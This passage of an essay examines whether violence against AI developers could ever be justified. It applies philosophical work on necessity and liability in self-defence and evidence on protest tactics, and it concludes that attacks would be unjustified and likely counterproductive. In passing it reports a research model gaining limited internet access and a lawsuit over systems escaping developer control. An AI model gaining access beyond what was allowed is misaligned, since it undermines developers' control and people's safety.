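Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti tech violence* makes the milder complaint that apocalyptic language feeds violence, and notes that the suspect in the Altman attack had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. People who warn of extinction therefore have good reason to explain why their warnings don't justify violence, as well as to condemn it.

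### Comparing harm with the chance of success

The simplest version of the necessity condition requires a defender to use the least harmful means that would avert the threat. Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) shows that this version fails when some means are more likely to work than others. Suppose a defender can shoot an attacker dead, with a 90% chance of saving his life, or disarm her and break her rib, with a 50% chance. Both might work, so the simplest version requires him to disarm her. It would require this even if disarming her had only a 10% chance of working.

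Lazar also finds it implausible that a defender may choose whichever proportionate option is most likely to work. If disarming the attacker had an 85% chance of success and killing her had a 90% chance, this rule would let him kill her to gain five percentage points. Lazar concludes that no fixed threshold or order of priority works, and that the defender must compare his options in pairs and ask whether the extra protection one gives justifies the extra harm it risks.

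In Lazar's illustration, one option inflicts 10 units of "morally weighted" harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second option is unnecessary because it inflicts five more units than the first and averts only four more. The weighting means that an injury to a bystander counts for more than the same injury to a culpable attacker. Doing nothing is usually an option, so a disproportionate harm will normally also be unnecessary.

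McMahan reached a similar view independently. In one of his cases, ten culpable people are about to kill 100 innocent ones. A rescuer can either kill all ten, with a 99% chance of saving all 100, or kill just one of the ten in a way that is certain to save all 100 but also kills two bystanders. McMahan thinks the rescuer should kill all ten and accept the slightly lower chance of success.

He also suggests treating the milder option as the default and asking whether the extra force would be proportionate to the benefit it adds. Suppose a victim can stop a murderer without harming him but will get a painful bruise, or can kill him and escape unhurt. Killing him would only spare her a bruise, so it is unnecessary, even though he is trying to murder her.

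If a lawsuit or a new law might also reduce the danger from AI, it is a mistake to compare an attack with extinction. The attack would have to be justified by the protection it added to the lawful campaign, and it might add none if it damaged that campaign.

Lazar judges necessity by the evidence available to a reasonable person in the defender's position. A defender may still shoot if a hidden button under his desk would raise a barrier but he has no way of knowing this. The same standard counts against a defender who ignores options he could easily have discovered. An opponent of AI can't make force necessary by convincing herself, without looking into it, that courts never do anything.

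Some philosophers would compare defensive harm with an even wider range of alternatives. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Choice, Defender can save Alice by killing her attacker, or save Vicky by making a loud noise that scares her attacker away, but doesn't have time to do both. Killing Alice's attacker is necessary to save Alice, but not to save a life. If that makes the killing impermissible, someone considering violence against AI developers must also consider peaceful ways of protecting people from other dangers, such as pandemics.

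### Whether needless force wrongs its target

Suppose someone attacked a company's developers when a court order would have stopped the company just as surely. Everyone in this debate would call the attack wrong, but they disagree about whether it wrongs the developers.

McMahan thinks that an unnecessary attack on the developers would violate their rights, because nobody can be liable to pointless harm. According to the standard opposing view, a person's liability depends on what he has done, regardless of the defender's other options, so the attack would be wrong without violating the developers' rights. Helen Frowe takes a position in between. She thinks that a person can be liable to more harm than necessary, provided that the harm is proportionate and would actually help to avert the threat.

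One objection is that this would let a murderer fight back whenever his victim could have escaped. McMahan replies that the murderer bears more responsibility for the situation, so he may not kill his victim. At most he may do something much milder, such as knocking the gun from her hand. Critics doubt that he is more responsible, since her choice to stay made harm unavoidable.

The opposing view is hard to defend when people threaten others by mistake. If the innocent twin in Mistake could simply step out of the way but killed the frightened homeowner instead, the homeowner would seem to have a complaint of her own. Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong explain this complaint by arguing that even a culpable threatener keeps a humanitarian right against serious harm that others could easily avoid inflicting.

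Developers who reasonably but wrongly think their work is safe resemble the homeowner more than the murderer. So needless force would probably wrong them, and they or their families could be owed compensation.

### Fighting back when it cannot help

A person who thinks nothing can stop AI might still want to resist. In Daniel Statman's case Western, Wayne is surrounded by men who have come to kill him. He can shoot one or two of them, but the others will certainly kill him. Since shooting can't save his life, the necessity condition seems to require him to submit. Statman thinks any theory with this result must be mistaken.

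Statman and Frowe suggest that Wayne's shots would defend his honour or moral status, even though they can't save his life. Flanigan instead sees futile resistance as a fitting protest. William Bell's 2026 article *Defensive Desert* argues that futile resistance may give aggressors what they deserve, which brings defence much closer to punishment.

McMahan is more doubtful. In his case Shock, a murderer must hold down a lever for several minutes to send a trolley towards his victim. She can give him a painful electric shock, but it won't save her because he has strapped himself to the lever. McMahan allows that the shock might be justified if it affirmed her dignity or deterred other murderers. Without some such benefit, he thinks the shock would be gratuitous and the murderer would not be liable to it.

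Another of his cases, Two Murderers, bears on AI companies that rivals would quickly replace. A woman with one bullet faces two murderers. If she shoots the first, the second will kill her a moment later. Frowe thinks that in cases like this the victim may shoot, because she prevents the first man from killing her. McMahan thinks that killing him to live a moment longer is disproportionate. Frowe's verdict seems right to many people, but both men are trying to commit murder, unlike AI developers.

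Wayne's case also differs from the AI case because his last stand endangers nobody else, and his attackers will kill him whatever he does. A futile attack on an AI company could ruin other people's remaining chances of survival. The attacker might feel that she had defended her own honour, but she has no right to do this by endangering billions of people who would rather live.

### Replaceable people and small delays

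Yudkowsky argues that private violence would be futile in this way. He thinks that if the head of a leading AI laboratory tried to close it, the owners would replace that person. If the owners closed it, the researchers would move to other companies. He thinks progress depends mainly on the supply of specialised chips, and if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. He also thinks no researcher has unique knowledge, and if one never made a particular discovery, someone else would make it or a different one a few months later.

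Many other campaigns can succeed a little at a time. If activists prevent one coal-fired power station from opening, the world will be slightly less warm. But stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people whom a superintelligent system would kill. If the remaining research eventually produced such a system, everyone would still die, slightly later. The delay would be less than 5%, because researchers work in parallel and losing some of them doesn't slow the work proportionately.

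This argument is strongest against the claim that an attack could *prevent* extinction. It doesn't prove that a delay would be worthless, because governments might use the time to negotiate a treaty, or researchers to find safer methods. But unlike an agreement that slows every company, a delay at one company leaves its rivals working. For the delay to help, the attack would also have to leave the negotiations and the safety research undamaged.

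### How an attack could raise the risk

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay posted online, lists many ways in which an attack could backfire. Three of them seem especially important:

- **Secrecy:** companies could cite security as a reason to hide their research, cancel outside audits and silence employees who raise concerns.
- **Securitisation:** governments could start treating opposition to AI as a security threat, and move decisions from public hearings to classified meetings.
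- **Lost trust:** officials could refuse to meet anyone associated with the cause, and the public could stop listening.

The essay adds that frightened executives might hurry, and that China's government would probably stop dealing with a movement linked to violence. These are predictions, not findings. They seem to conflict with the essay's claim that violence wouldn't change the overall course of AI development, but the two are compatible if companies can replace staff more easily than campaigners can regain the trust of a few sympathetic officials.

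One reader suggested that a violent faction would stay separate from the mainstream, as radical environmental groups have, and might do the mainstream little harm. Another pointed out that people who favour violence are unlikely to correct the essay's mistakes in public. The author admitted deliberately leaving out the best case for the other side. So the list shows that backfire is plausible, but not how likely it is.

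An example with invented numbers shows why the chance of backfire matters so much. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 10%, and that an attack has three possible results:

| Result | Probability | Change in the risk of extinction | Change weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack slows the most dangerous work | 5% | Down 1 percentage point | Down 0.05 points |
| The attack backfires | 30% | Up 0.5 points | Up 0.15 points |
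| The attack makes no difference | 65% | None | None |
| **Total** | 100% | | **Up 0.10 points** |

The attack raises the risk from 10% to 10.1%, which amounts to 8.2 million more expected deaths, even though backfiring would raise the risk by only half as much as success would lower it. With the other numbers unchanged, the attack would reduce the risk only if its chance of success exceeded 15%.

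That result doesn't depend on how bad extinction would be. If extinction were twice as bad, both the possible benefit and the possible damage would double. This is another reason to reject the critics' inference, because a person who thinks extinction would be an unimaginable catastrophe has even more reason to avoid making it more likely.

With a more favourable assumption, such as a 20% chance of success, the total would come out slightly in favour of the attack. But nobody knows the real probabilities, and the people most tempted to attack are likely to be those who overestimate the chance of success. Even with a favourable total, the attack would still have to add more protection than a peaceful alternative and meet the other conditions on defensive harm.

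### Evidence from other movements

Historical evidence could replace some of this guesswork. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or expel an occupier. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%, according to Resilience, a website about social and environmental change. Chenoweth attributes nonviolent success largely to mass participation and to defections among security forces and elites.

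Movements choose their own tactics, so the comparison isn't an experiment. A group that can draw large crowds has less need of weapons, while others may turn to violence because a brutal government has already crushed peaceful protest. Critics also point out that many campaigns classed as nonviolent included riots. Chenoweth later found that since 2010 fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded, though only 8% of violent ones had. None of these campaigns was much like an attempt to regulate an industry.

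Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) is closer, because it concerns public opinion in a democracy. He studied Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. He used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, since rain keeps people indoors for reasons unrelated to politics. He found that the violence probably moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, enough to decide that year's election. The method assumes that rain affected votes only through protests, and other researchers have questioned that assumption because weather affects many other things.

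However, Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in a 2019 study that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased local voters' support for spending on public schools.

Researchers have also run experiments in which people read about violent or nonviolent protests and then give their views. Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021) combined the results of many of these experiments in *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support*. Nonviolent protest increased support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. The estimate for violent protest was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so violence could have had no effect or a small one in either direction. The experiments can't measure what happens later, when a movement frightens people or the police crack down on it.

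The evidence is most mixed on "radical flanks", the more extreme groups within a movement. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found in six experiments that extreme protest, such as vandalism or blocking roads, reduced support for the movement. But Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found in two experiments with 2,772 people that a faction using radical tactics, including property destruction or violence, increased support for a moderate faction in the same movement by making the moderates seem more reasonable.

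Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory in 2024. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's M25 motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But the protest was nonviolent, and the survey measured attitudes to an organisation rather than changes in the law.

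Chenoweth and Schock (2015) examined the outcomes of 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns and found that, on average, they did not benefit from having an armed movement alongside them. Some scholars had argued that an armed group can help moderates by making them seem less threatening, or by creating a crisis that only the moderates can resolve. But campaigns with an armed movement alongside them tended to attract fewer participants, which was associated with less success, although the paper's case studies found some short-term advantages.

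Terrorism may be the closest comparison to a private attack on an AI company. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms studied 28 groups that the American government had designated as foreign terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved only 7% of their 42 policy objectives. Many of those objectives were extremely ambitious, so peaceful groups might have failed too, but the result does not support the idea that desperate violence usually works.

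Newer research also suggests that the number of participants matters. Films For Action (2026) reported a study in which nonviolent campaigns won sooner if many people took part from the start, and one of the researchers suggested building broad support before taking visible action. *Do Protests Work?*, a literature review, reports 90% confidence that protests work in some contexts but uncertainty about how far the results generalise.

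Together, these studies give moderate support to peaceful protest. They don't establish that every radical act backfires. But to justify violence, an attacker would need evidence that it would reduce the danger from AI, and none of these studies comes close to providing that.

### The lawful means still open

Opponents of AI development had several less harmful options in early December 2026. The most direct was a lawsuit that nonprofits filed on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Besides a freeze on frontier AI, the plaintiffs want the court to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint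 calls unlawful, including building superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs must also show a loss of their own. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms threatened by AI. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of claim in a 2023 case about a health insurer. Persuading a judge to freeze much of an industry will be far harder. As of the day after the filing, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling.

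State governments have gone to court too. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, but the episode shows that a company can stop such training without anyone attacking it.

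Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. People who oppose a slowdown can also sue. Another lawsuit alleges that four AI companies illegally agreed to slow development, so even a voluntary slowdown may need new legislation to protect it.

Congress had not regulated advanced AI by the November elections, but the Democrats, who won control and take over in January 2027, have stressed the need to do so. A bill was already before the old Congress, and Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which safety advocates considered weaker (The Next Web, 2026). Any new law would normally need the signature of President Trump, who favours rapid development but has said he is open to more guardrails.

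Employees can put pressure on their companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter did not include a threat to stop work. A joint refusal to work on the most dangerous systems would put far more pressure on the companies than individual resignations do.

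### What it would take to exhaust them

"We have tried everything" is easy to say, so it helps to ask what would count as failure in each case:

| Means | Position in late 2026 | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofits' lawsuit | Filed on 12 November | The judge refuses to act, and the higher courts agree |
| Florida's request for outside oversight of OpenAI | Pending in mid-November | The same |
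| Federal legislation | New Congress due in January 2027 | Congress or the president blocks every serious proposal, and the next elections don't change this |
| Action by employees | An open letter to the government | Large numbers refuse to work, and the companies carry on anyway |

By this standard, none of these means had failed. Some can't be used up, because a legislature that rejects a bill this year can pass it next year. Their main weakness is that they may be too slow, although a judge can order a company to pause while a case continues.

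People can also be responsible for their own lack of options. In a case called Damage, a victim who could stop an attacker with a Taser destroys the Taser, leaving himself only a gun. Many people would say that he can't claim that he needed to kill. Jonas Haeg disagrees when the attacker is culpable, but thinks that earlier choices make it harder to justify force against someone who isn't. An activist who never wrote to a legislator, supported a lawsuit or joined a campaign is in a similar position if she later says that violence is her only option.

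Even if all these means really failed, violence would not be necessary, because peaceful strikes, open civil disobedience and another election would still be available. If those failed too, dossier.today's question of what to do next would be painful. But running out of peaceful options would not justify violence that would probably make things worse.
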